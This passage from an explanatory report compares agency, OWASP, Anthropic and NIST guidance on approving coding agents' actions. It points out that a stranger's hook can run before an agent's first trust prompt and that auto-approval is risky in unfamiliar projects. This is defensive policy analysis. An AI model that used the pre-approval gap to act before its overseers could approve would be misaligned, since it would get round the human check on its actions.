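The agencies don't mention what an agent may do before its first approval. They are concerned that a permission granted at startup may be out of date later, which is a different problem from an action taking effect before approval. An agent could therefore check every request the model makes, as they recommend, and still run a stranger's hook before the trust prompt. Of the three, only Anthropic directly addresses the period before the first approval, probably because it had to fix several flaws there. Its practice is looser than the identity rule, since it doesn't ask again when a trusted project's settings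 change.

The agencies are more cautious about what agents should do, and recommend using them only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. That would rule out much of the work developers now give to coding agents. For riskier actions, they suggest approval by several agents when the stakes are moderate, and by a person as well when the stakes are high. This fits the evidence on fatigue, because it saves people's attention for the few decisions that most need it.

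OWASP also warns against automatically accepting an agent's actions in unfamiliar code. Auto mode differs somewhat because a second model checks many of the actions, but a developer following the advice strictly would switch to manual mode for a stranger's project.

NIST, the US standards agency, has not yet published comparable rules for agents. It plans separate guidance for single agents and for groups of agents under *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, a project to adapt its existing security controls to AI. By late October 2026 it had released a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, meaning systems that make forecasts or classify data. The final guidance could usefully include an automated test of what runs before approval, which neither the six agencies nor OWASP recommends.
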